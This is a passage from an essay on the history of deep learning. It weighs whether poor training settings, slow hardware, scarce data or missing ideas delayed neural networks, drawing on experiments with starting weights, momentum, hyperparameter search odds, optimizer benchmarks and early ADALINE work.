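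Each unit started with connections from only 15 randomly chosen units in the layer below, and the weights were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The earlier calculation suggests that this works because the error signal can keep most of its strength across 11 layers. With 15 such weights per unit and a slope of 0.25, each layer multiplies the signal by √15 × 0.25, or about 0.97.

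The researchers then multiplied all these starting weights by a constant. The final error was 0.074 at the original scale, 0.083 at twice the scale and 0.35 at four times the scale. At half the scale it was 16, more than 200 times as high as at the original scale. Halving the weights roughly halves the factor by which each layer multiplies the signal, so over 11 layers the signal becomes about 2¹¹, or 2,048, times weaker. Starting weights that were too small raised the error far more than weights that were too large, which fits Hinton's recollection that the weights in the early deep networks were typically too small.

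Momentum mattered as well. It began at 0.5, reached 0.9 after 1,000 updates and went on rising towards a ceiling. Using the best of six learning rates in each case, the researchers found these errors on the training images:

| Task | No momentum | Ordinary momentum, ceiling 0.9 | Ordinary momentum, best ceiling | Nesterov's variant, best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.074 |
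| Digits | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 7.7 |

Rumelhart's team used ordinary momentum. The mathematician Yurii Nesterov published his variant, which calculates the slope slightly further ahead, in 1983. Most of the gain came from using momentum at all and from raising it above 0.9, and anyone in 1986 could have set it higher. The family-tree network had already used a momentum that rose during training.

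Researchers studied momentum closely in the 1990s, but their theory dealt with the last phase of training, when the network is already near a solution and momentum brings little benefit. Some advised against using it. In deep networks, the long early phase matters more. Sutskever and his colleagues found that a run with high momentum could be useful even when it seemed to make no progress, because lowering the momentum too soon led to a worse final result. The mistaken belief that momentum helped little came from theory, and faster computers would have helped correct it only if someone had thought the experiment worth running.

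The team also trained recurrent networks on problems designed to make them fail. In one, the network had to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 80 steps. The team scaled the recurrent weights so that signals would neither die out nor explode. The network was wrong in 39% of cases without momentum and in 0.025% with the best momentum setting. The input weights also had to suit the task. A standard deviation of 0.001 worked better on tasks with many irrelevant inputs, and 0.1 worked better on the others.

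These results strongly support the premise that bad settings made early trials of deep and recurrent networks fail. The non-linearity and the learning method were both old, and changing the numerical settings was enough to make the networks work.

But knowing the right settings would not have been enough in 1986. One training run of the curves autoencoder took 750,000 updates with 200 examples each, or 150 million presentations, and the network had about 840,000 weights. At six operations per weight for each presentation, a run needs about 760 trillion operations, which would have taken at least 240 years on the Lisp machine Hinton used to program backpropagation. Researchers could have trained smaller deep networks on easier tasks, and for those the starting weights might well have determined whether training succeeded.

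### A network from 1989, trained again in 2022

The best direct comparison between old and modern practice uses a network that worked. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had about 1,000 units and 9,760 adjustable weights, and it learned from 23 passes through a set of 7,291 images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 5% of 2,007 new digits.

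In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original run. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* has since turned his blog post about it into exercises for students. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. He also had to guess some details, including the exact formula for the starting weights, though the 1989 paper does say that their range depended on the number of inputs to each unit. LeCun's group was therefore already guarding against saturation two decades before Glorot and Bengio published their formula for starting weights.

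Karpathy's copy made 82 mistakes on the 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in 1989. He then added modern techniques one after another, keeping the amount of data and the size of the network the same:

| Change, added to those above it | Setting or invention? | Passes | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (copy of the 1989 network) | – | 23 | 82 |
| Different error function, no tanh at the output | setting | 23 | 87 |
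| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, plus weight decay | invention, plus a setting | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | technique absent from the 1989 paper | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, and rectified linear units in place of tanh | invention, plus a setting | 80 | 32 |

The total improvement was about 60%. Very little of it came from settings alone. The error function was a choice between known options, since Sara Solla and two colleagues had shown the advantages of the newer one in 1988. Changing it eliminated the network's mistakes on the training images, of which there had been 45, but did nothing for new images. Karpathy also checked two other settings separately. More passes through the original data did not substantially help, and neither did rectified linear units by themselves. (A rectified linear unit outputs its total input if that is positive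 and zero otherwise.)

Most of the improvement came with image shifting and dropout, which both stop a network from memorising its examples. Shifting is simple enough that someone might have thought of it in 1989, though Karpathy was unsure whether anyone did. AdamW and dropout were invented later, and nobody could have found them by trying more values of the old settings. The table doesn't separate the effect of weight decay from that of AdamW, because the two were added together. Karpathy also reports no systematic search for a better learning rate or better starting weights, so the old method might have done slightly better with more tuning.

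More data helped without any new technique. When Karpathy trained the copy on 50,000 images instead of 7,291, for 100 passes, its mistakes fell from 82 to 54. Adding all the modern changes cut them to 24. The 1989 network had a training error of only 0.14%, so it had little to gain from settings that would make it learn its training examples better. LeCun's group had good enough settings and needed more examples, ways to get more out of the ones they had, and eventually a larger network.

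### Hinton's list of causes

The Waterloo slides give Hinton's list of causes (data, computers, starting weights and non-linearity) second-hand, but his own lectures cover all four. *The ups and downs of back propagation* covers the first three. On the fourth, he says in his Turing Award lecture, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, that rectified linear units "turned out to be easier to train".

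He is the main witness for bad settings, but of the four causes he gives more weight to slow computers and small data sets. At the start of the earlier lecture, he calls these two the real reasons people abandoned backpropagation, and he brings up the starting weights only later. In the Turing lecture, he describes pretraining, dropout and rectified linear units as "a few technical advances" and calls the growth in computing power the deciding factor. He told the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview that VoiceTube transcribed, that he had long suspected the algorithms and the use of labels, but "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale".

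The experiments mostly support his account, though they separate the causes more clearly than his recollections do. The evidence is weakest that the non-linearity was a separate cause. Tanh was available in the 1980s, LeCun's group used it, and Sutskever and his colleagues trained sigmoid networks with 11 hidden layers once the starting weights were right. Good starting weights are less critical with rectified linear units, because their slope is 1 for any positive input and so does not shrink the error signal. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found that, on tasks with large labelled data sets, deep networks of these units could reach their best performance without pretraining.

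Glorot and Bengio's results show the effect of too little data. Their best tanh network was wrong 15.6% of the time when trained on an unlimited supply of shape images. A five-layer tanh network with the same kind of starting weights was wrong 50.5% of the time when trained on only 100,000 images. That gap is three times as large as the one between good and bad starting weights for tanh. On the photographs, the new starting weights lowered the error by only two or three percentage points and left more than half the answers wrong. For large tasks like these, better settings were often necessary but far from enough.

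Sensitivity to settings also harmed neural networks indirectly. In the 1990s many researchers moved to support vector machines, a rival method that learns only one layer of weights. In Hinton's account, these needed less expertise and gave repeatable results. A method that works only for experts will seem unreliable to everyone else, even if some people know good settings.

No record of the Berkeley trial's settings is known. The network learned exclusive-or, so identical starting weights probably don't explain the failure. The students may well have kept settings that suited exclusive-or when they moved to the larger task. The range of starting weights could have saturated a network with many more inputs, and the learning rate could have been far too high. In the 1986 method, the error is summed over all the examples, so a task with 400 examples instead of four can make each step up to 100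 times as large at the same learning rate. A network trained this way might never settle, however long it ran. This assumes the students were using backpropagation, which is a little more likely if Hinton's *The ups and downs of back propagation* correctly dates its invention to 1981 rather than 1982. A second run with a much lower learning rate would have tested whether the rate was too high.

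## How many runs it takes to tell a bad method from bad settings

One more run at Berkeley could have tested one suspect setting, but if that run had also failed, any of the other settings could still have been the cause. The third premise of the argument is that researchers stopped before trying enough settings. The number they needed to try depends on how rare the good ones were.

Suppose that a method is sound and that it works with a fraction p of the plausible combinations of settings. A researcher who picks one combination at random has a chance of 1 − p of seeing it fail. If the researcher tries n combinations, picks each one independently, and rejects the method when all of them fail, the chance of rejecting a good method is

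(1 − p)^n

### The price of a fair trial

If one combination in twenty works (p = 0.05), the chance that two tries both miss is 0.95², or about 90%. The chance that sixty tries all miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. At two days a run, which is roughly how long the Berkeley students waited, sixty runs on one machine take four months. At Norvig's guess of five seconds a run, they take five minutes.

To bring the chance of a false rejection down to 5%, a researcher needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) tries, which is close to 3/p when p is small:

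| Fraction of settings that work | Chance that two tries both fail | Tries needed | Time at two days a run | Time at five seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 5 | 10 days | 25 seconds |
| 0.1 | 81% | 29 | 58 days | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.05 | 90% | 59 | 118 days | 4.9 minutes |
| 0.01 | 98% | 299 | 1.6 years | 25 minutes |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 2,995 | 16 years | 4.2 hours |

This way of estimating the odds is older than backpropagation. The 2024 review *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* cites a 1958 paper by Brooks for it. Researchers in the 1980s could have done the calculation, but they would have had to guess p.

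### Why grids waste runs

Researchers who search systematically have often used a grid, which means choosing a few values for each setting and running every combination. Four values for each of seven settings takes 16,384 runs. With sixty runs and six settings, a grid can test only about two values per setting, because 60^(1/6) is about 2. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that if the values are picked at random instead, the same sixty runs test sixty different values of every setting.

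Choosing settings at random instead of from a grid makes a large difference when only a few of them affect the result. Suppose a researcher tries three learning rates with each of three numbers of hidden units, and the number of hidden units hardly matters. The nine runs have then tested only three learning rates, while nine runs with random settings would have tested nine.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared random search with a 2007 study that had tuned networks with one hidden layer by grid search, using about 100 runs per data set on average. They drew settings at random from roughly the same ranges. With seven settings to choose, eight random runs did as well as the grids or better. When they added options for preparing the data, which made nine settings, they needed 32 runs to beat the grids consistently, because many of the new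 options did harm. With 64 or more runs, searching all nine settings gave better networks than searching the original seven.

Bergstra and Bengio also estimated how strongly each setting affected accuracy. On any one data set, only one to four of the seven settings mattered. The learning rate always did, but the other important settings differed between data sets. For example, the number of hidden units mattered on one and the penalty on large weights on another. A researcher with a new task therefore can't save runs by building a small grid around the important settings, because nobody yet knows which they are.

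In the formula, p depends only on the settings that matter. If half the range of each important setting is good, two important settings give p = 1/4, and a researcher needs 11 random tries. Four give p = 1/16, and the researcher needs 47. Varying any number of unimportant settings at the same time does not increase the number of tries needed.

### Learning from each result

Neither a grid nor a random search uses the results of earlier runs, so all the runs can be done at the same time. A researcher who studies each result before choosing the next settings can often use far fewer runs. Suppose that only the learning rate matters and that one of 15 possible values works. The error jumps about if the rate is too high and barely falls if it is too low, so each failure shows which way to move. A researcher who starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time needs at most four runs.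 Trying the values in random order takes eight runs on average and 15 at worst. If each run takes two days on a single machine, the worst case is 8 days with halving and 30 with random order. A laboratory with 15 machines would do better to try every value at once and finish in two days. But with four such settings there are 50,625 combinations, too many to run at once, so clues from earlier runs become much more valuable.

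Software can also use the results so far to choose the next settings. Bergstra reported in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that random search was good enough for ordinary neural networks on several data sets but unreliable for deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time before the final training. Two methods that used earlier results did significantly better on the hardest of the deep belief network problems. Until then, people had done most of the tuning, and according to the paper they can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible. But in the 2012 experiments, random search over 32 settings of a deep belief network equalled a careful combination of manual and grid search on four of seven data sets and beat it on one.

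Sequential search needs fewer runs, but extra machines do not speed it up, so turnaround time again sets the pace.

### What the formula leaves out

The biggest problem is that nobody knows p in advance. If p is high, even a few failures are informative. For one of their image tasks, Bergstra and Bengio advised anyone whose first four random runs all scored below 70% to look for a problem other than the settings. Five tries would have been plenty in Kolen and Pollack's exclusive-or trials, where p was at least a half, but on a harder task p might be a hundred times smaller.

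A recent benchmark gives some measured values. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, drew 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimizers. An optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes from backpropagation into changes to the weights. They estimated how fast each combination would reach a target on nine tasks, including translation and image recognition, and counted it as a failure if its average speed score was 0.2 or less. (A score of 1 means reaching the target exactly within the time budget.)

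| Optimizer | Settings varied | Combinations that failed | Tries needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (on one machine) | 4 | 1% | 1 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 9 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 9 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 19 |

The last column applies the formula to their failure rates. These figures probably make the optimizers look better than they should, because the researchers chose ranges that they knew contained good settings for all nine tasks. Someone testing a new method wouldn't know which ranges to search.

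The benchmark also shows that the best method can depend on the number of tries. With five or fewer, DiLoCo gave the best expected result because it rarely failed. With more tries, NAdamW and Muon overtook it. When the researchers picked the best settings for each task separately, Muon's average score was 1.97 and DiLoCo's 1.28.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, found a similar effect on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon adjusts all the weights between two layers together, as a single table of numbers, whereas AdamW, an older method, adjusts each weight separately. After tuning, Muon made better use of the same data in every comparison. But when the researchers picked one of 23 candidate settings at random, the average loss (the error that training reduces) over the run was 13.7% worse than the best candidate's for Muon and 7.5%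 worse for AdamW. Muon's advantage on the language models was only 3% to 4%, so a researcher with one random try for each method would probably have ranked AdamW first. With five tries, the shortfalls shrank to 1.7% and 0.4%, too small to obscure Muon's advantage.

Settings also interact. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, notes that good pairs of learning rate and weight decay lie along a narrow diagonal, because the two act largely through their product. The formula still holds, since p is the share of good combinations whatever shape they form. But people who change one setting at a time may stop at a decent pair and miss a better one further along the diagonal, because changing either setting alone makes the result worse.

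The formula treats each run as either a success or a failure, but real runs give more information. If a network gets 60% of its answers right when guessing would get 10%, the method can learn something. Partial success like this should make a researcher more patient, and in that case sixty runs is too high an estimate.

However, the formula holds only if the tries are independent and the researcher varies the setting at fault. If all sixty runs use the same bad starting weights because nobody thought to change them, p is zero within the range searched and more runs won't help. The same is true if the program contains a mistake.

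Suppose that half of all new methods are sound, that a sound method works with 5% of settings, and that a bad one works with none. After two failures, the probability that the method is sound has fallen only from 50% to 47%. After sixty, it is about 4%. Two failures are almost no evidence, but collecting better evidence can take more time than it is worth. If only one new method in ten is sound, a group that gives every method sixty runs will use 540 runs on the nine bad ones for each good one it finds. On one machine, those 540 runs take almost three years if each lasts two days, or 45 minutes if each lasts five seconds. The Berkeley students may have been right to go back to knowledge-based systems, even though they had learned almost nothing about whether neural networks worked.

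### The same mistake with today's training algorithms

In recent research, the old method is often the one with bad settings. Researchers who propose a new optimizer tune it carefully and compare it with a standard one, the baseline, that they have tuned much less. A weak baseline "can make a mediocre method look strong," according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) checked how much of the reported progress came from this. It compared AdamW, the standard choice for language models, with ten alternatives. The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion weights and were trained on 20 to 160 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight.

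They tuned in three phases. In the first, they tuned every setting of every optimizer for six combinations of model size and data. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In the second, they used six more combinations and retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with the amount of data or the size of the model. In the third, they fitted a formula to these twelve results and used it to choose settings for the largest models. They checked the formula with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

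They defined an optimizer's speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the optimizer had used. A speed-up of 2 means that AdamW needs twice as much data. Most of the earlier claims shrank:

| Optimizer | Speed-up reported earlier | Speed-up after fair tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights |
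| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 on average for optimizers of its type |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average for optimizers of its type |
| Sophia | 2 | not significant below 500 million weights |

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as retuned AdamW at any model size. A single setting, the learning rate, could account for much of the difference between this result and the earlier claims. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights by changing only that setting. Several of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Soap's developers had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim came closest to the retuned result.

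Comparing two optimizers at the same settings isn't fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. In one test, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated Soap's lead over Mars, another optimizer.

Slow computers don't adequately explain these weak baselines. For a similar benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 hours of processor time, or roughly ten hours each, and some of the models had 720 million weights. A few more runs of AdamW on a much smaller model would have taken little processor time. Tuning every method thoroughly takes far longer, since 30,000 hours is more than three years on one processor.

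Even this effort did not settle the ranking. Semenov and colleagues found that AdEMAMix and Mars performed best on their largest standard models, but Wen and colleagues ranked Muon and Soap above Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights, and partly to their own more extensive search for learning rates. Two groups can both tune carefully and still rank methods differently, because each ranking holds only for the conditions in which the group tuned.

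### Disputes over the retuned results

Qiu, Chen and colleagues soon challenged the finding that Muon's advantage fades as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), they argued that it came from poor settings on the larger models, where a full search takes too much compute. They tuned a model with 190 million weights and used a rule to adjust the settings for larger ones. Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times on models with up to 1.4 billion weights. When the researchers instead adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up at that size fell below 1.1 times. If they are right, the researchers who had found undertuned baselines in earlier work also undertuned the new methods on their own largest models.

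Small tuning errors matter because the loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computation needed to reach it. In one of the searches by Wen and colleagues, changing two minor settings of AdamW lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By the same calculation, this 1% drop corresponds to about 20% of the computation, as much as many of the disputed speed-ups.

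Some of the original team later preserved more of Muon's advantage by replacing weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each table of weights constant (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*). Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion weights was then 20% to 30%, compared with about 10% before. Muon also beat AdamW at 8 billion weights, but in that test the researchers had chosen the settings for both optimizers by hand.

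The 2025 study predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with up to 72 billion weights at NVIDIA and found Muon and SOAP consistently better than AdamW. Their result counts against the prediction but doesn't test it exactly, because the prediction was for far less data and much smaller batches. They also set the learning rates by matching the typical size of the weight changes across optimizers, which guards against bad settings less well than a separate search for each optimizer.

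The result can also reverse depending on what is measured. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but each of its steps took longer, and AdamW reached intermediate levels of loss in less time. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared language models after fine-tuning, a further round of training that adapts them to particular uses. The AdamW models did better once the original training had used enough data.

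Uneven tuning still inflates claims for new methods. Xin re-examined a version of Muon that varies the weight decay during training. With the same settings for both versions, the new one appeared to reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned each version separately, the factor fell to 1.03, and about 90% of the advantage in loss disappeared. The remaining advantage was real, since all four repeat comparisons favoured the new version, and the share that survived tuning rose from about 10% to 21% as the models grew eightfold. The trend rests on three sizes of tiny model, with at most 15 million weights active at a time, but it suggests that a fair test on small models can understate a gain that matters on large ones.

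The problem extends beyond language models. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) analysed papers on neural networks that learn from graphs, such as molecules or social networks. In 67.1% of those papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it already had in another paper. Bad settings are one likely reason, though differences in test procedure could also contribute. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, advises reporting how many trials each method received and whether the baselines had the same tuning budget, which could make such gaps easier to spot.

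## Whether faster computers would have brought success sooner

The fourth premise is that faster experiments would have exposed the mistakes of the 1980s. If runs had been fast enough, a researcher could have tried sixty combinations of settings in an afternoon and given neural networks a fair trial. Nobody can test this premise directly, because it concerns what people would have done with machines they never had, but several episodes come close to testing parts of it.

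### Branwen's Catch-22

Fast computers existed in the 1980s, but few people could use them. Gwern Branwen describes a Catch-22 in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his newsletter *2019 News*. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive prototypes on existing supercomputers, and the prototypes would have justified spending more. But to find those techniques, they first had to run many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, and nobody would pay for that. So researchers succeeded only once a trial cost almost nothing. Branwen thinks that if they had known the right techniques from the start, AI would have improved gradually from the 1980s onwards, without the sudden jump of the 2010s.

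The deep autoencoder that Sutskever and his colleagues trained on images of curves took about 760 trillion operations per run, far too many for Hinton's Lisp machine. The fastest supercomputers of the mid-1980s could reach about a billion operations a second, so one of them might have finished a run in nine days. But a researcher who didn't already know good starting weights and a good momentum, and needed sixty tries to find them, would have had to ask for 17 months of computer time, perhaps going most of it without a successful run.

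The roboticist Hans Moravec described the same obstacle in 1998, while it was still in place. In a book chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that the best supercomputers could do a few million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and that matching the human brain might take 100 million. He expected that nobody would use these supercomputers for AI, because physicists needed them for simulations and a $20 million machine was too valuable to tie up imitating one person. He wrote that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable." In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a paper from the same year, he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s.

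Branwen returned to Moravec's forecast in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). People usually date the start of modern deep learning to AlexNet, a network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. A graduate student had trained it on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each, in a computer that cost perhaps $1,500 to build, about 13,000 times less than Moravec's supercomputer.

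If Branwen is right, the fourth premise needs rewording. The supercomputers of the 1980s were fast enough for some of the decisive experiments, but each failure on them cost too much, so researchers needed cheaper experiments.

### Why the best methods may look worst at first

Branwen adds a second reason why researchers might have missed neural networks for so long. When computers are weak and data scarce, researchers can improve a program by building in their own knowledge of the task. Rumelhart did this when he devised a better description of verb sounds and no longer needed hidden units. Branwen calls this the "sweet shortcut", a play on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton pointed to cases in which general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example,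 methods that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation.

Suppose that a hand-built program is wrong 20% of the time and a general one 40%, and that each tenfold increase in computation cuts the first error rate by a tenth and the second by half. After one increase the error rates are 18% and 20%, and after two they are about 16% and 10%. Researchers who compare the programs at the start will all choose the hand-built one. The general method then gets little money or attention, so it stays behind, and its poor record seems to confirm that the choice was right. Branwen calls this an "epistemic trap". It ends only when computers become so cheap that someone can get an undeniable result with almost no funding.

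The weakness of this account is that bad methods also perform poorly at first, and they far outnumber the good methods that do. A poor first result gave researchers in 1985 no reason to persist. In the invented example, the useful evidence is how quickly each error falls as computation grows, which a researcher could measure only by training at several sizes. Branwen concedes the difficulty. He asks which graph he should have believed in the 1990s, and can't remember any that plotted neural networks' performance over time.

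### An old algorithm on a graphics card

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence that speed could matter by itself. The team used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. For years, the best results had come from increasingly complicated methods, and plain networks with many layers had seemed no better than shallow ones. The team asked whether such networks really failed or just needed more training time, the same uncertainty the Berkeley students faced.

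They trained five plain networks with ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, which did the forward and backward passes about 40 times as fast as a standard processor:

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Hours of training | Wrong answers on test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

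The best previous results were 0.39% and 0.40%. The new record meant only four fewer mistakes in 10,000, so it's safer to say that a plain network had caught up with the complicated methods than that it had clearly beaten them. But the same group soon lowered the error to 0.31% by combining several networks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) noted in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* that the last substantial improvement by anyone else was by then seven years old.

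All five runs together took about 15 days. At a fortieth of the speed, they would have taken about 20 months, and the best network alone would have taken six months. Few people would wait six months to learn whether a method that everyone considers inferior can match the alternatives. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

Besides using faster computers, the team rotated, stretched and warped the training images at random before each pass through the data, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Part of this technique dated only from 2003, and the team credited the technique with the networks' ability to recognize new images of digits despite having millions of weights.

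They also used good starting weights, drawn from a range of ±0.05, close to the ±0.055 that Glorot and Bengio recommended in the same year for layers of 1,000 units. By Glorot and Bengio's calculation, each layer of the nine-layer network multiplied the typical error signal by about 1.04, so the signal hardly changed on its way down. With the range most people used at the time, the factor would have been about 0.66, and only about 4% of the signal would have reached the lowest hidden layer. A group with the same graphics card and the usual starting weights might therefore have got a worse result and blamed the network's depth.

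The team's results show that an old learning algorithm could set a record with the right machine, data and settings. The team didn't report a run with the usual weights or without the warped images, so it's unclear how much each factor contributed.

### Data, software and belief

Andrej Karpathy, who retrained LeCun's 1989 network, argues that computing infrastructure and software have limited progress in deep learning for decades. AlexNet's design and training method would have looked very familiar to LeCun in 1989, so Karpathy gives most of the credit for its success to thousands of engineers. Some made chips faster and hard drives bigger. Others built Google's image search, which supplied the first labels for the ImageNet pictures, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, through which paid workers corrected those labels. Karpathy can't name any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward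 by ten years.

The graphics cards illustrate his point about software. Until 2007, programmers could use a card for other work only by writing the calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few groups ran neural networks this way, with modest gains in speed. In 2007 the manufacturer NVIDIA released CUDA, a language for general programming on its cards, and three years later Cireşan's team reported their fortyfold speed-up.

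Karpathy's account supports the view that ideas were not the main shortage, but it weakens the claim that computer speed was. In his rerun, most of the improvement came from techniques or extra data. A laboratory that received a 2012 computer in 1989 would still have lacked a million labelled photographs to train on.

Even with a successful trial, the Berkeley students might have had trouble convincing anyone. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue from interviews and computational analyses that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning. A benchmark is a shared test on which researchers compare their methods. If an unfashionable method publicly outscores its rivals on a benchmark such as MNIST, sceptics have to explain the result away. Without such a test, the students had only their own judgement to go on.

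Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, has said that "the ideas were all there" and that three things were missing: labelled data, computing power and the conviction that the combination would work. Branwen quotes this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he describes a case in which only the conviction was missing. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model much larger than any before it, at an estimated cost of about $5 million. Google's laboratories had the hardware, money and staff to do the same. According to Branwen, they hadn't because they didn't believe making models bigger would work so well, and five months later nobody had trained a comparable model. Five months is a short time for such a project, but if he is right about Google's reasons, having enough computing power for an experiment doesn't ensure that anyone will choose to run it.

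### When the missing piece was an idea

Faster computers help least when the fault is in something nobody thinks to change. Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff faced this problem at Stanford in the 1960s. Their ADALINE was a single artificial neuron that multiplied its inputs by weights, added them up and gave one of two answers, depending on which side of a threshold the total fell. An early version was a box with 16 switches for entering a pattern on a four-by-four grid. The researchers read the error off a voltmeter and turned knobs to reduce it, until they found a way to automate the adjustments.

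They trained it by a gradient method, using the gap between the desired output and the total before the threshold. That gap changes smoothly with the weights, so each adjustment could reduce it a little. The method worked because they knew the correct output for the single unit. When they added a second layer, they no longer knew the correct outputs for the hidden units and needed to pass the error back through those outputs.

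The outputs made this impossible. A step-shaped unit gives the same answer for every total above its threshold, so a tiny change in a weight almost never changes the output. The slope of the step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it has no defined slope. With a slope of zero, the backpropagation rule gives a hidden unit an error signal of zero as well:

δ_j = 0 · Σ_k δ_k w_kj = 0

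A network of step units trained by gradient descent wouldn't learn at all, even on a faster computer, because the gradient is zero and multiplying it by any learning rate still gives zero. A saturated sigmoid unit does learn, but very slowly, and a computer a thousand times as fast can partly make up for that.

Widrow and Hoff looked for other ways to train two layers. In one design, the output was the majority vote of several ADALINEs. If the majority was wrong, a rule adjusted only the units in that majority that were closest to switching. The second layer, which counted the votes, stayed fixed. Widrow told Anderson and Rosenfeld that the team never found a method that could adjust both layers, and that they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. They eventually gave up. Hoff went to Intel, where he helped invent the microprocessor, and Widrow found uses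 for single units, such as cancelling noise on telephone lines.

Slow experiments can't explain this failure. Widrow recalled that the ADALINE learned a new pattern almost at once, while Rosenblatt's rival machine was still working. Widrow could therefore run experiments quickly, but he still didn't arrive at smooth units for years.

Researchers can only search over options they have thought of. If the shape of a unit's output counts as a setting, as it does on Hinton's list of causes, a search over shapes would have found the fault. But Widrow saw the step as part of what a neuron was, so he would not have thought to vary it, and the chance of success within the range he searched was zero.

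Yuxi Liu, who has collected the history of backpropagation, was also puzzled that none of the early researchers found it. He offers six guesses, from most to least likely:

1. They had bad luck.
2. They followed the biology of the time, which treated neurons as all-or-nothing devices.
3. They thought of learning as a way to construct logical functions, which have no slopes.
4. They expected gradient methods to get stuck in local minima.
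5. They wanted to match digital computers, which work in discrete steps.
6. They wanted to keep their distance from cybernetics, which included the mathematics of control.

Only the fourth has much to do with computing power. Liu thinks that with cheap computers and data, the early researchers would have seen that local minima are mostly harmless. The last concerns control theorists, who already had a method very close to backpropagation in the 1950s.

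Computing power can sometimes replace a missing idea. Without backpropagation, a researcher can still estimate the slope for each weight by changing that weight slightly, running the network again and measuring how the error changes. According to Werbos, Minsky once built a learning machine that estimated its slopes one at a time, and it didn't work. This method needs one forward pass for every weight, whereas backpropagation gets all the slopes with about as much computation as three forward passes. The slow method would have taken about 6,200 times as much computation for NETtalk, which had 18,629 weights, and about four million times as much for the largest network that Cireşan's team trained. A much faster computer could have made up for the lack of backpropagation on a small network with smooth units, but the extra computation needed grows with the number of weights.

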